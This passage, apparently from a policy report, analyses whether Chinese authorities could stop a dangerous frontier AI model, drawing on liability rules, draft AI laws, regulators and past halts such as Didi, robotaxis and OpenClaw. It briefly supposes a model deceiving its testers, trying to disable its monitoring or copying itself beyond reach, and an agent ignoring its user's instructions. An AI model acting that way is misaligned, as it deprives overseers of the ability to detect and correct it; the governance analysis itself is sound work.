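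Fault liability encourages precautions that a court can recognise. A developer would have a good defence if it had tested its agent thoroughly, but not if it had skipped standard tests. If nobody in the industry tests for deception, though, a court may not consider a developer negligent for leaving that test out. People's Court Daily's *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026) mentions two Chinese cases about AI hallucinations, a first in which the provider was not liable and another, about an invented criminal charge, in which it was. Members of the court's judicial committee also said that companies could be liable for obvious violations by users even before a victim complained.

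Open-source developers get more protection. *以人为本智能向善* (2026), another article from the same newspaper, says a court may find that someone who gave away code and disclosed its functions and safety risks bears no liability. Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University defends this exemption on state television's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026), arguing that such developers can't control what others do later. He adds that a failure to develop is the greatest danger to *anquan*. His argument is fair to a hobbyist who shares a small program, but with a frontier model the danger is that the developer can't control later use, and the exemption gives a company less reason to think about that before publishing.

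More generally, no company could pay for a catastrophe, so the threat of liability can't make it take the full harm into account. When the court presented its opinion, it quoted Xi on timely measures to prevent loss of control, but the opinion's articles deal mostly with faked voices and faces, privacy, consumer protection, self-driving cars and intellectual property.

### Plans for a general AI law

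The court also notes that China has no dedicated AI law. The national legislature put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* reports that no official draft has appeared. The government has instead been adding AI provisions to existing laws. An October 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law added Article 20 to the chapter on state support for cybersecurity. The article commits the state to funding AI research and improving risk monitoring, so it creates no duties for developers.

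Three groups of legal scholars have written drafts of their own, and these would fill several of the gaps.

- The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposes a dedicated AI regulator, special duties for general-purpose models and licences for high-risk activities. The outline of its latest version would make developers monitor and prevent catastrophic crises caused by loss of control, and would extend this duty to agents.
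- Scholars at the China University of Political Science and Law prefer rules graded by risk. Their recent work calls for safety standards for frontier models and for accountability when extreme risks materialise.
- A group at Nanjing University published a 13-page "basic law" in April 2026. It lists high-risk activities, including those that affect life and safety, but leaves most details to later regulations.

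AI Safety in China reported in 2025 that an update to one expert draft also added protection for whistleblowers. This could help when models are deployed internally, because employees may be the only people who know about a problem.

None of the drafts has official status. Two articles in state media in April 2026 argued against a general law, warning that it would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology. One also argued that conditions were not ripe. Even Zhang Linghan, who led the work at the China University of Political Science and Law, has defended a more gradual approach. In essays summarised by AI Safety in China, she suggests adding AI provisions to other laws, such as the one on road traffic, as they come up for revision. That would work well for self-driving cars but less well for frontier models, because no existing law covers the dangers of training one.

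### Military systems

The civilian rules also don't apply to the armed forces. The People's Liberation Army answers to the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs and which issues its own regulations. The CAC can't require the army to register a targeting system or suspend one that fails. If the company in the example sold its model to the army, the model's earlier registration would provide almost no information about how it behaved in a weapon.

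Chinese military writers worry about unreliable AI. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). Some of the defence experts he read doubted whether commanders could trust AI whose reasoning they could not follow, and thought that poor data or enemy deception could mislead it. They also saw weaknesses in the army's testing and technical standards. Journal articles like these are better evidence of what specialists know than of what commanders will do.

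Officers have their own reason to reject a weapon that might fail in battle. But if they believe the United States is about to deploy something similar, they also have a reason to accept one early, as the race models predict. Any check would come from the army's own testers and procurement officials, who belong to the same chain of command as the people who want the system. Outsiders would probably not learn the results.

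### Which bodies can compel a developer

Several agencies share the civilian work, but only some of them can force a company to act.

| Body | Main role | Power over a developer |
|---|---|---|
| CAC | Registers public AI services | Can refuse registration or suspend a service |
| MIIT | Promotes and regulates industry | Can issue binding rules, such as those on ethics review; its institutes only test and advise |
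| Ministry of Commerce | Controls technology exports | Can block a transfer abroad |
| TC260's AI Safety Working Group | Drafts standards | None directly, but the CAC can use its standards in registration |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Brings experts together and represents them abroad | None; it can only advise and persuade |

TC260 created its working group on AI safety in March 2026. Before that, a group that also handled quantum computing and other new technologies did most of the committee's work on AI safety. The chair, Zhou Bowen, directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which builds AI models, so he has both technical knowledge and a stake in the group's standards. The vice-chairs come from CNCERT and CAICT, as well as from a research institute of the police ministry and a state body that tests information technology. At the first meeting, Zhou called for the group to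 anticipate frontier risks. The group's published priorities for 2026 include agents, safeguards and data protection, but AI Safety in China lists no separate standard on loss of control among them.

The China AI Safety and Development Association is China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls its emergence a pivotal moment for the country's governance of frontier AI. The association grew out of work by leading experts, several of whom take catastrophic risks seriously, and this makes it useful for contacts with foreign researchers. But it has no legal power to inspect a company or demand a model for testing.

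The people most concerned with loss of control therefore tend to work in advisory bodies, while the CAC, which has the strongest powers, built its system around public content. In *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Asia Society warns that support from national leaders achieves little without agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise action. China has agencies for each of these tasks, but none is responsible for all three before a dangerous model is released. In an emergency, party leaders could override these divisions and order a company to stop, even without a specific rule.

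## Cases in which the Chinese state stopped or slowed a technology

Since 2018, Chinese authorities have stopped or slowed several technologies and companies, sometimes within days and without a rule written for the purpose. None of these cases involved a frontier model that people could no longer control, so they are only indirect evidence of how the state would handle one. But they show how quickly officials can act, what prompts them to act, and how long they stick to a decision.

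| Case | What set it off | Time until officials acted | Who acted | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Group's share sale, 2020 | A speech by its founder | 10 days | Financial regulators and the Shanghai Stock Exchange | Years |
| Didi's app, 2021 | A share sale in New York | 4 days | CAC | 18 months |
| New video games, 2021–2022 | Worry about children's gaming | No single starting point | National Press and Publication Administration | Almost 9 months |
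| Gene-edited babies, 2018 | News reports | 1 day for an inquiry, 4 for a halt | Health and science authorities | Permanent |
| Driver assistance, 2025 | A fatal crash | 18 days | MIIT | Stricter rules followed |
| Robotaxi permits, 2026 | A mass breakdown in Wuhan | Under a month | MIIT and two other agencies | About 3 months |

### Finance, data and children's games

Ant Group runs the payment app Alipay and had built a large lending business on top of it. In November 2020, two days before Ant was due to sell shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong, the authorities suspended the sale. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had just criticised financial regulators in public, and many foreign reports treated the suspension as punishment for this.

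Angela Zhang, a law professor who wrote a book on how China regulates technology companies, thinks the regulators had a real concern about Ant. In *How China Regulates Tech* (2024), an interview with Justin Hendrix, she explains that Ant presented itself as a technology company to avoid the licences and requirements that apply to financial firms. Its estimated value was $320 billion, more than that of the bank JPMorgan, and regulators feared a bubble that could endanger the financial system. Zhang thinks this concern grew into a campaign against the whole sector because the regulators reported Ma's speech to the top leadership.

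The campaign soon reached Alibaba, the online retailer that Ma also founded. On Christmas Eve 2020 the competition regulator announced an investigation in a single sentence on its website. Alibaba's shares fell by more than 13 percent the next trading day, a loss of over $100 billion. Four months later the regulator fined the company $2.8 billion, and the shares rose by 7 percent because investors had feared worse. A Chinese regulator can therefore punish a listed company severely before proving anything. Z.ai is now listed too, so it is open to the same pressure.

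Didi, China's largest ride-hailing company, listed in New York on 30 June 2021, although officials had reportedly advised it to wait. Two days later the Cyberspace Administration of China opened a cybersecurity review, and it then ordered app stores to remove the app. The regulator was worried about data on Chinese passengers and roads, not the safety of the rides. A year later it fined Didi about $1.2 billion, and in January 2023 it let the company sign up new users again. People who already had the app kept using it to order cars throughout.

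New video games need a licence in China, so the regulator could freeze them without issuing an order. It stopped publishing approvals from late July 2021 until April 2022. Games already on sale remained available, but during the freeze the regulator limited under-18s to an hour of online play on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. The CAC can similarly delay the launch of a new AI service by not acting on its registration.

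Officials had motives other than preventing accidents in all three cases, but they didn't always wait for damage before acting. They stopped Ant before any bubble had burst and Didi before any known leak of its data to a foreign government. Financial regulators had seen bubbles before and knew what to look for, and data security is a central part of the CAC's job. No Chinese agency has comparable experience with AI systems escaping control.

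### Gene editing and self-driving cars

In November 2018 the biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. Chinese guidelines from 2003 already forbade this but carried no serious penalties. The health authorities ordered an inquiry the day after the news broke, and the science ministry soon halted his work. A court sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019. An amendment to the criminal law that took effect in March 2021 made it a crime to implant gene-edited embryos.

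The halt seems to have held, but by then the twins had been born and another woman was pregnant with a third gene-edited child. Several American scientists had known of He Jiankui's plans, while the Chinese authorities apparently learned of the births from the press. Investigators found that he had forged an ethics approval, so his small team had done forbidden work inside China for about two years with paperwork that looked correct. An AI developer could hide a dangerous internal project in much the same way, especially if the only prior check was its own ethics committee.

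The Xiaomi case concerned a highly visible consumer product. On 29 March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7 electric car hit a concrete barrier on a motorway in Anhui province, killing three students. Its driver-assistance system had been steering until seconds before the impact. In April the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology summoned carmakers and told them to stop advertising such systems as "autonomous driving" and to stop testing unfinished features on customers. The ministry later drafted mandatory safety standards. In September Xiaomi recalled more than 110,000 cars and fixed them with a software update over the internet. It could do this because it still controlled the software in every car it had sold.

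The 2026 robotaxi case is the closest of these to an AI safety halt. On 31 March more than 100 driverless taxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on the streets of Wuhan, stranding passengers and blocking traffic. Local police said a system fault was the likely cause. According to a Bloomberg report in The Star, *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), MIIT and two other agencies summoned officials from cities with robotaxis and stopped issuing new permits, so companies could not add cars, start test projects or enter new cities. Baidu's service in Wuhan also stopped, but its competitors Pony AI and WeRide kept their existing cars on the road.

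China resumed issuing robotaxi permits after an industry-wide review ended in late June, according to a second Bloomberg report, *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (The Star, 2026). One of the first went to Momenta for trials in Shenzhen, where the city government had meanwhile lowered the barriers to robotaxis. Neither Baidu nor the government has published the cause of the breakdown, so other developers can't check their own systems for the same fault.

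Both reports rely on unnamed sources. The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports* notes that Reuters could not immediately verify the suspension and that the ministries did not respond. But residents' videos of Baidu's cars returning to Wuhan in July fit Bloomberg's account, so a suspension probably happened.

Regulators were willing to freeze a strategic industry's expansion over a breakdown with no reported deaths, but safety may not have been their only motive. They had also frozen robotaxi permits in late 2024, after Wuhan residents protested that the cars would put taxi drivers out of work. A hundred cars stalled in a large city are also a public embarrassment. Officials might feel much less pressure to act if an AI model deceived its testers inside a company, because that would cause no traffic jams or protests.

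The state acted after the harm in all three safety cases. In *Progressive AI regulation* (2026), Zhang Linghan, the legal scholar who favours gradual AI legislation, praises regulators for intervening when a technology begins to cause tangible social concerns. That approach works well if the first accident is small and the technology stays where officials can reach it. Cars meet both conditions, but if people lose control of an AI system, the first serious accident could be too severe to remedy afterwards.

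### Warnings and subsidies for OpenClaw

The Chinese state's response to the AI agent OpenClaw is the best available evidence of how it treats general-purpose AI. Some officials went further than the public warnings described earlier.

In early March, state-owned companies and government agencies began telling their staff not to install OpenClaw on office devices. One person told Reuters that regulators had told employees of state-owned companies not to use it, in some cases even on their own devices. Another, who worked at a government agency, said the agency had advised against using it but had not banned it. The number of workplaces that received such instructions is not public. Global Times reports that an account linked to the state-secrets authority urged agencies to use extreme caution.

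Data security was the main reason for these steps. *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw* (Liao and Chen, 2026) describes a CNCERT alert about weak default settings that let attackers take over a computer. *China warns users of risks from 'OpenClaw' AI agent, urges tighter controls* (MLex, 2026) reports similar concerns in the Ministry of State Security's manual. These concerns are mostly about misuse.

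The police ministry's information-security centre warned of a risk closer to loss of control. It said on 13 March that OpenClaw's permission controls could fail while the agent was working, so that it might ignore its user's instructions or delete data (Cui 2026, *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*). Nine days later CNCERT and an industry association advised people to run OpenClaw only on separate or isolated machines and never with administrator rights. The advice was voluntary, but following it would limit the damage from an accident.

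Local governments were promoting the same software. On 7 March Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, proposed subsidies and financing of up to 10 million yuan ($1.4 million) for companies that built notable OpenClaw applications, along with free computing power and cheap offices. The Standard's *China's Shenzhen backs OpenClaw AI with subsidies despite Beijing's security concerns* reports that a research centre under the city's health commission had trained thousands of people to use the agent the week before. Another Shenzhen district, Futian, used OpenClaw to build an agent for its civil servants. Shenzhen Government Online reports that government departments across the country were asking the supplier of a similar product, "Government Lobster", for AI "digital employees".

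The central government took a similar approach in May, when the CAC, MIIT and the state planning agency issued joint guidelines on AI agents. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports that the guidelines list safety and controllability first among their principles and recommend 19 uses for agents, from scientific research to social governance. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* cites an analysis by the magazine Caixin that describes the guidelines as a way to reach the AI Plus target for 2027. The CAC was therefore also helping to promote agents.

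This response was arguably proportionate, because OpenClaw caused no known disaster in China and a general ban would have been a drastic response to leaked passwords and deleted files. The episode is therefore weak evidence that the state would tolerate something much worse. It does show that officials acted first to protect the government's own information.

Officials also had no developer in China to summon. An Austrian programmer, Peter Steinberger, wrote OpenClaw and published the code on GitHub, an American site, and OpenAI hired him in February. AI Safety in China reports that the AI Industry Alliance, a Chinese industry body, focused instead on the cloud companies that many people used to run OpenClaw, collecting good practices from them and testing their security. It makes sense to put pressure on cloud companies, but they can't control the copies people run on their own computers.

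### Leniency, crackdown and easing

Angela Zhang argues that Chinese regulation shifts between permissiveness and severity partly because regulators answer to the top leadership. They do little while leaders favour an industry, so problems grow, and news of them reaches the top late and in distorted form. Once leaders signal that they want action, every agency tries to prove its loyalty and goes too far. News of the damage to the economy is also slow to reach leaders, who then reverse course abruptly.

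Zhang calls this the "dynamic pyramid model", and its three features are hierarchy, volatility and fragility. The campaign against technology companies fits it well. Regulators let Alibaba and the games company Tencent buy competitors for more than a decade, punished the sector for about 18 months, then eased off in early 2022. Zhang sees the same pattern in China's response to Covid-19, where the government kept strict controls for years and then lifted them abruptly.

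Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI is in the lenient phase. The rules are strict about political content, but she thinks they offer the public little other protection. The CAC approved services from 11 companies two weeks after its generative AI rules took effect in August 2023, and lawyers told her that registration became easier later that year. By January 2024 Chinese organisations had introduced 238 large language models, but only about 40 had approval to serve the public. Zhang sees this gap as a sign of how much activity the rules don't cover.

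She gives several reasons for this leniency. The government has a stake in the growth of AI companies because it invests in them, supplies them with data and buys their products. American chip restrictions have made it more anxious to keep up, and a weak economy has made it reluctant to frighten investors again. AI had also not yet threatened social stability. The Decoder's *China's lax AI regulation is a strategic move to bolster domestic tech* reports her view that a massive abuse of AI could make the government suddenly strict.

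Zhang's main worry is that strict measures would come too late. She points out that Chinese authorities can act forcefully in a crisis, but that delay can make the damage very hard to reverse. According to the University of Cologne's *A new paper by Angela Huyue Zhang*, by the time top policymakers see the full harm from AI, it may be too late to undo it. Regulators can supervise an overvalued lender for several years while it shrinks, but they may not have that long to deal with a model that has copied itself to other computers.

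The events of 2026 support only part of this account. Regulators froze robotaxi permits within a month of a breakdown that threatened nobody's hold on power, and the freeze ended after one review instead of growing into a campaign. That response was quicker and milder than her model would predict. Some agencies warned about OpenClaw while others encouraged it, which looks more like the lenient phase she describes.

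Yukyung Yeo's review of Zhang's book *High Wire* leaves open whether AI will follow the cycle. Yeo doubts that a relaxed American approach would keep China's relaxed, because the CAC already controls online content strictly. Yeo also questions Zhang's claim that the CAC lacks capacity, since the agency is politically powerful even if it has less money and experience than older ministries. For accident risk, Zhang's concern seems stronger, because a politically powerful agency can still lack the engineers it needs to tell a dangerous model from a safe one.

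Chinese leaders might regulate the AI industry more strictly if it took the lead than if it were struggling. The crackdown on internet companies began when they were rich and confident, and the government became more lenient when the economy weakened. Carnegie Endowment (2025) also traces cycles in Chinese AI policy and expects them to matter more now that Chinese models compete at the frontier. But one crackdown is very little evidence that success leads to stricter regulation, and Chinese leaders have since seen the damage it did, which may make them reluctant to repeat it.

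### Local governments and the companies they supervise

Provinces, cities and districts do much of the daily work of supervision, but they also need the taxes, jobs and prestige that the companies bring. *Techno-Federalism* (2025) argues that central, local and market power together shape AI policy, contrary to the usual picture of a single-minded state. Zhang notes that the city of Beijing had 38 of China's 70 large models in May 2023, which gave it a strong reason to promote them. That month, the city announced measures to develop generative AI, including help with training data.

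Shenzhen and Shanghai both passed laws in 2022 that require advance assessment of high-risk AI, but neither explained how to decide which systems are high-risk. Zhang considers such provisions closer to formalities than to working controls. She also expects the central government's pro-growth signals to discourage cities from adding stricter rules.

After Longgang offered subsidies for OpenClaw, districts in Wuxi, Hefei, Hangzhou and Nanjing, as well as the city of Changshu, made nearly identical offers within weeks (Cheng, *China's OpenClaw push*, 2026). A district that held back for safety reasons would have risked losing start-ups to its neighbours, much as a cautious developer risks falling behind competitors.

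The central government can overrule a district, but it often relies on local officials to tell it what is happening. After the Wuhan breakdown, the ministries asked local governments, including cities that had tried for years to attract robotaxi companies, to review themselves. Provincial offices also test models for AI registration, so the first official to see a problem may work for a province that wants the model to succeed.

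This pull varies by city. Cheng found that Beijing and Shanghai offered no special incentives for OpenClaw and mainly set limits. Both cities host several leading AI developers, so the local governments most relevant to a frontier model may be more careful than Longgang. They may also simply have less need to attract companies.

### Power over companies and power over accidents

A government can have complete power over a company and still be unable to stop what the company has made, most clearly when it is an open-weight model. Xiaomi could repair its cars because they still received its software, and the CAC could stop new people from installing Didi. Nobody can send repairs to copies of a model that are already on other people's computers, or stop new people from installing those copies. Officials could make Chinese websites delete the weights, but foreign sites would keep them, and people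 who had changed their copy could share it under another name.

Z.ai could delay the GLM-5.3 weights by two weeks only because it had not yet published them. After publication, officials would not know where the copies were. According to AI Safety in China's summary, the Tongji University scholars who proposed a risk centre for open-source AI also note that China lacks adequate means to track how open models spread.

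A halt could also come too late if a model acts quickly. The fastest response in the table took a day and the robotaxi freeze took weeks, and in every case people already knew that something had happened. An agent that attacked another system could do its damage in hours, and only an automatic control or an engineer watching at the time could stop it. The state can require companies to install such controls in advance, but punishing them afterwards would not stop the attack.

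Intervention can be expensive even when the state has time to act. The crackdown of 2020 to 2022 wiped more than $1 trillion off the value of Chinese technology companies, according to The Strategist's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*. Alibaba lost over 75 percent of its market value. Zhang thinks the campaign probably widened the gap between Chinese and American technology giants, although the government may have hoped to push investment towards more strategic technologies.

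A halt would do even more harm to a developer that led the world by a few months. In Gan's model, a six-month lead over an equally equipped follower lasts 4.4 months once the leader halts. A halt as long as the robotaxi freeze would use up about two-thirds of that time, and one as long as Didi's would lose the lead. Chinese leaders who knew this would want strong evidence of danger before ordering a halt. Ant is a partial counterexample, since they stopped it even though it was the world's largest financial technology company, but no American competitor was about to take its place.

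However, the Chinese state has more ways to stop a developer than most governments. Frontier models need large data centres, and the state could order their operators to cut off a company's computing power. The state has helped build some of this computing capacity, and in 2023 alone the science ministry approved 25 public computing platforms for AI. It could also order engineers to stop work, and He Jiankui's prison sentence shows that it will prosecute a scientist.

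State funds invest directly in AI companies and hold "golden shares", small stakes in important subsidiaries that give officials a say in business decisions. Officials can also block or reverse deals. China Policy describes an order to unwind a transaction as a sign that Beijing now regards AI agents as strategically sensitive.

Chinese courts and legislatures would rarely prevent the state from restricting a technology. Angela Zhang writes in a November 2025 article, reprinted by the Dhaka Courier, that Chinese authorities can impose sweeping controls with little institutional resistance, which she thinks has both benefits and drawbacks. *Let a Thousand AI Regimes Bloom* (2025), her institute's summary of the article, contrasts China's volatile system with American courts and state governments, which slow regulators but allow local experiments and make the American system more resilient.

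Controlling computing power gives the state some control even over open-weight models. At one byte per parameter, a model with 2 trillion parameters needs about 2,000 gigabytes of memory, or 25 advanced chips with 80 gigabytes each. Few individuals own that many, so the state could shut down most copies of such a model inside China by ordering Chinese cloud companies to stop running it. The order would not affect copies abroad or on the private servers of companies and universities, and smaller models can run on a single machine.

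The Chinese state's means of stopping or slowing a technology are most useful against a danger that develops over weeks in a known data centre, such as a training run that produces worrying test results. The state could stop that run more easily than most governments, if officials learned of the results and believed them. This advantage shrinks once a developer publishes the model's weights, so requiring developers to test powerful models before publication would do more to preserve the state's power to intervene than any new penalty after an accident.

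## Accident reporting in China and the record of other industries

Chinese officials can halt a dangerous AI system only if they learn that it is dangerous. The developer's engineers would usually be the first to notice a serious failure, and their warning might have to pass through managers, a city government and a ministry before it reached anyone with the power to act. China has little experience with such warnings about AI, but decades of it with warnings in mines, hospitals and railways.

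### Drexel and Kelley's argument

In *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe*, published in Foreign Affairs, Drexel and Kelley (2023) argue that the danger of AI accidents is more severe in China than anywhere else. They open with the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear disaster. It began with a flawed reactor and operators' mistakes, and the Soviet authorities then made it worse. Drexel and Kelley think China could have a similar disaster with AI because it is in a hurry and hides its failures.

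Their main example of haste is the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's attempt to industrialise China within a few years. An estimated 30 million people starved during it, between 1959 and 1961. They also cite China's rush into commercial satellite launches in the 1990s, when a rocket crashed into a town and killed an unknown number of people, and He Jiankui's gene-edited babies. They see the same impatience in the government's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030.

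Drexel and Kelley's examples of concealment are closer to the problem of AI accidents. In the 1990s at least a million people contracted HIV by selling blood or receiving contaminated transfusions. Local officials suppressed reports for years, and many were later promoted. Officials also hid the SARS epidemic for about four months from late 2002, and lost critical weeks at the start of Covid-19. They argue that officials conceal bad news because those who report it to a superior risk losing their positions.

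They add that censorship stops the country from learning, because when accidents disappear from the news, the public can't demand safer products and comes to think of new technology as harmless. In an Ipsos survey published in 2022, nearly four in five Chinese respondents thought that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 percent of Americans. *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), which Drexel wrote with Caleb Withers for CNAS, the same Washington think tank, repeats the conclusion that an AI catastrophe is especially likely to start in China.

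Drexel and Kelley explain well why officials hide bad news, but they say little about how often it happens. They chose disasters that fit their view and did not count the accidents that China prevented or handled well. Mao's famine resulted from a policy he imposed as national leader, so it is a poor guide to a software failure in a private company. Two of their examples of machine-speed accidents come from other countries: the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading briefly cut the value of American shares by a trillion dollars, and NotPetya, a Russian cyberattack on Ukraine that spread around the world.

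Part of their argument would also weaken if China took the lead. They write that ambitious challengers usually accept more risk than established leaders, much as a desperate follower does in some of the race models. A leading Chinese company would no longer be a challenger. But officials' fear of reporting failure doesn't depend on who is ahead, and a Chinese lead could strengthen it, because they would not want to embarrass a national champion.

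### Death ceilings

The best measurements of concealment come from a programme meant to make officials care more about safety. China officially recorded 14,675 deaths in industrial accidents in 2003, according to a commentary in the Taipei Times (2004), which questioned the statistics. That December a gas-well explosion killed 243 people. In 2004 the central government began setting each province an annual "death ceiling" for each category of accidental death. Exceeding a ceiling harmed officials' chances of promotion.

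Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, compared the number of deaths each province reported with its ceiling. Nobody can control accidents down to the last death, so if officials reported honestly, a province with a ceiling of 100 should be about as likely to report 102 deaths as 98. Instead, they found a sharp break at the ceiling in every category, with many reports just below it and far fewer just above.

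They call this pattern suggestive of manipulation. Real precautions could explain some of it, because a province close to its limit in November might shut its most dangerous mines until January, but precautions are too imprecise to stop the count so exactly at the ceiling. Officials could do that much more easily by leaving out a victim who dies later in hospital, or by recording the death under another category.

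The size of the break can't show how many deaths officials hid in total, and it doesn't mean that the programme failed. Provinces that tied the careers of city officials to safety as well had larger falls in accidental deaths, which Fisman and Wang take as a sign that incentives at different levels of government reinforce each other. But these provinces also gave city officials a stronger incentive to hide deaths, so better concealment could account for part of the difference.

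A regulator could easily recreate this problem with AI. If the CAC judged its provincial offices by how few AI incidents they reported, the offices would report fewer incidents whether or not the systems became safer. Engineers would do the same at a company that cut their bonuses after every incident.

An earlier study, Fisman and Wang's *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (2015), looked at what happens before an accident. It counted a company as connected if one of its top executives had held a high-level government post. NBER's *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections in China* reports that from 2008 to 2013, connected companies had 0.084 workplace deaths a year per 1,000 employees, 3.5 times the rate of 0.024 at other companies. After a fatal accident, connected companies' shares fell and their connected executives tended to leave. Connections therefore seem to have helped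 companies avoid costly safety measures but not the consequences of an accident.

These are correlations, but they are relevant to a leading AI developer, which would probably have close ties to the state. In Chinese industry, companies with such ties seem to have received less supervision until a fatal accident. The optimistic view, by contrast, treats the ties as a way to control a company.

### The fall in coal-mine deaths

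Coal mining was long China's most notorious industry for fatal accidents. The official figures have improved enormously.

| Year | Reported deaths in coal mines | Deaths per million tonnes of coal |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 6,995 | 4.94 |
| 2010 | 2,433 | 0.749 |
| 2018 | 333 | 0.093 |
| 2021 | 178 | 0.044 |

Reported deaths fell by 97 percent between 2002 and 2021, while output almost tripled. There is good reason to doubt the exact numbers. In July 2008 an explosion at the Lijiawa mine in Hebei province killed 34 miners and a rescuer. The mine's owners and local officials kept the explosion secret for 85 days, partly by paying journalists not to report it.

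Concealment can't explain most of the improvement, though. Even if the 2002 figure was complete and mines hid four out of every five deaths in 2018, the true toll in 2018 would have been 1,665, which is 76 percent lower than in 2002. There would have been no improvement only if mines had hidden 95 percent of deaths in 2018 and none in 2002. That is very hard to believe, because cover-ups were common in the earlier period too.

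The fall also has a physical explanation. The government closed thousands of small, badly equipped mines and moved production to large mechanised ones, which need fewer people underground. The Taipei Times commentary had predicted that campaigns after disasters would not make Chinese workers safer without stronger legal institutions. In 2008, Suttmeier's *The “Sixth Modernization”?* still called China's rate of industrial accidents unacceptably high and recommended foreign help in building modern regulators and a safety culture. The coal figures suggest that the Chinese state could greatly reduce a familiar danger even while officials were adjusting the numbers.

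An AI near miss would be easier to hide than a death in a mine. A dead miner's family and colleagues know he is missing, and inspectors can count the bodies. If a model tried to disable its monitoring and an engineer stopped it in time, the only record might be the developer's own log.

### SARS, Covid-19 and the Wenzhou crash

China has twice tried to repair a system after a failure that embarrassed it before the world, with very different results.

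The first failure involved SARS, a severe respiratory disease that spread from southern China in November 2002. It infected more than 5,300 people in China and killed 349, according to *The SARS Epidemic and Its Aftermath in China*, which calls the epidemic the leadership's worst social and political crisis since the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989. Officials admitted the scale of the outbreak in Beijing only after Jiang Yanyong, a retired army surgeon, told journalists in April 2003 that the city was hiding cases. The government dismissed the health minister and Beijing's mayor.

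China then built a reporting system meant to make such a cover-up impossible. From 2004, hospitals could enter infectious disease cases directly into a national database, so the disease-control centre in Beijing could see them without waiting for the county, city and province to pass them on. Officials said this cut the average reporting time from five days to four hours. Drexel and Kelley put the investment in the new public-health measures at $850 million.

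In December 2019 doctors in Wuhan began to see patients with an unexplained pneumonia. The new system should have alerted Beijing, but hospitals deferred to local health officials, who wanted to approve cases before anyone entered them. The head of the national disease-control centre learned of the outbreak on 30 December from documents leaked online. On 3 January police reprimanded Li Wenliang, an eye doctor who had warned colleagues in a private chat. Wuhan reported no new cases for more than a week that month, while the city and province held their annual political meetings.

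On 20 January, China acknowledged that the virus spread between people. By then, Drexel and Kelley write, seven million people had travelled from Wuhan to other places. The database worked, but the people who were supposed to use it waited for permission. Yang (2026), in *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better?*, stresses that China had spent the years since SARS trying to strengthen this kind of surveillance.

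The rest of the early response was more effective. Swaine (2020) concludes that the central authorities generally followed the procedures they had set up after SARS, with good results in the end. He identifies the initial reporting as the major exception, in which both local and central authorities failed. He wrote in mid-2020, so his assessment doesn't cover the government's abrupt abandonment of its Covid controls at the end of 2022. His distinction still matters for AI, because even a capable government can respond too late if an accident is reported slowly.

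The second failure was on the railways. On 23 July 2011 a high-speed train near Wenzhou ran into another that had stopped after lightning damaged the signalling. The sociologist Alvin So gives the toll as 40 dead and 192 injured. The authorities dismissed three railway chiefs the next day, which Carnegie Endowment (2011) criticised as a symbolic gesture that could distract from a proper review. The railway ministry had already acknowledged that lightning could disable the system but had no emergency plan for trains stopped this way.

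Workers buried some of the wreckage at the site, and the public suspected a cover-up. But passengers and residents had already posted pictures and questions on Weibo, a Chinese social network, so officials could not conceal the accident. The government reduced top speeds from 350 to 300 kilometres an hour, suspended approval of new lines and ordered safety checks. In December 2011 an official inquiry published a report that blamed poor management and design flaws in the signalling equipment, and named 54 people as responsible.

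In 2013 the government also dissolved the railway ministry, which had both run and regulated the trains, and gave these tasks to separate bodies. Trains between Beijing and Shanghai returned to 350 kilometres an hour only in 2017. By the end of 2021 China had about 40,000 kilometres of high-speed track, and no accident on it in the decade after the Wenzhou crash had come close to that toll. Drexel and Kelley list the crash among the disasters whose reforms did little for public safety, but they seem to be wrong about high-speed rail.

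One reason for the different outcomes is that the railway engineers were repairing a known fault. They could inspect and replace the signals, and run the trains more slowly in the meantime, without needing a junior official to volunteer bad news. The disease system depended on somebody in Wuhan reporting a danger that was still uncertain, when the report would get that person into trouble and superiors could hope the problem would go away.

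Publicity also helped on the railways, because officials could not easily deny that a train had been wrecked on a viaduct. The delay did less harm than it did with the virus, which spread further every day. Faulty signals in other places did not become more dangerous during the five months officials took to publish their findings.

The railways were no better than the hospitals at acting on early warnings, since the ministry had known about the lightning and done nothing. In both cases the Chinese state learned mainly from a disaster that everyone could see. Learning this way should help with AI products that fail in public, as driver assistance did in the Xiaomi crash. A case of a model deceiving its testers inside a company would be much more like the first cases in Wuhan. Few people would know about it, they would be unsure what it meant, and the danger could grow while managers discussed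 whether to tell anyone.

China has not repeated the reform of the railway ministry for AI, where MIIT remains both promoter and regulator.

### Emergency guidelines for AI services

China's Emergency Response Law divides the handling of emergencies into four phases, from prevention to reconstruction. TC260's *Practical Guidelines for Cybersecurity Standards* (2025) apply these phases to AI services. The committee took public comments on a draft for two weeks in December 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on TC260 guide on generated artificial intelligence service security emergency*. It issued the final version in September 2025, seven months after the National Emergency Response Plan listed AI among the risks to monitor.

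Zhang and colleagues, who want every frontier developer in China to have a frontier safety policy, suggest further measures for each phase.

| Phase | What the guidelines ask of companies | What Zhang and colleagues propose |
|---|---|---|
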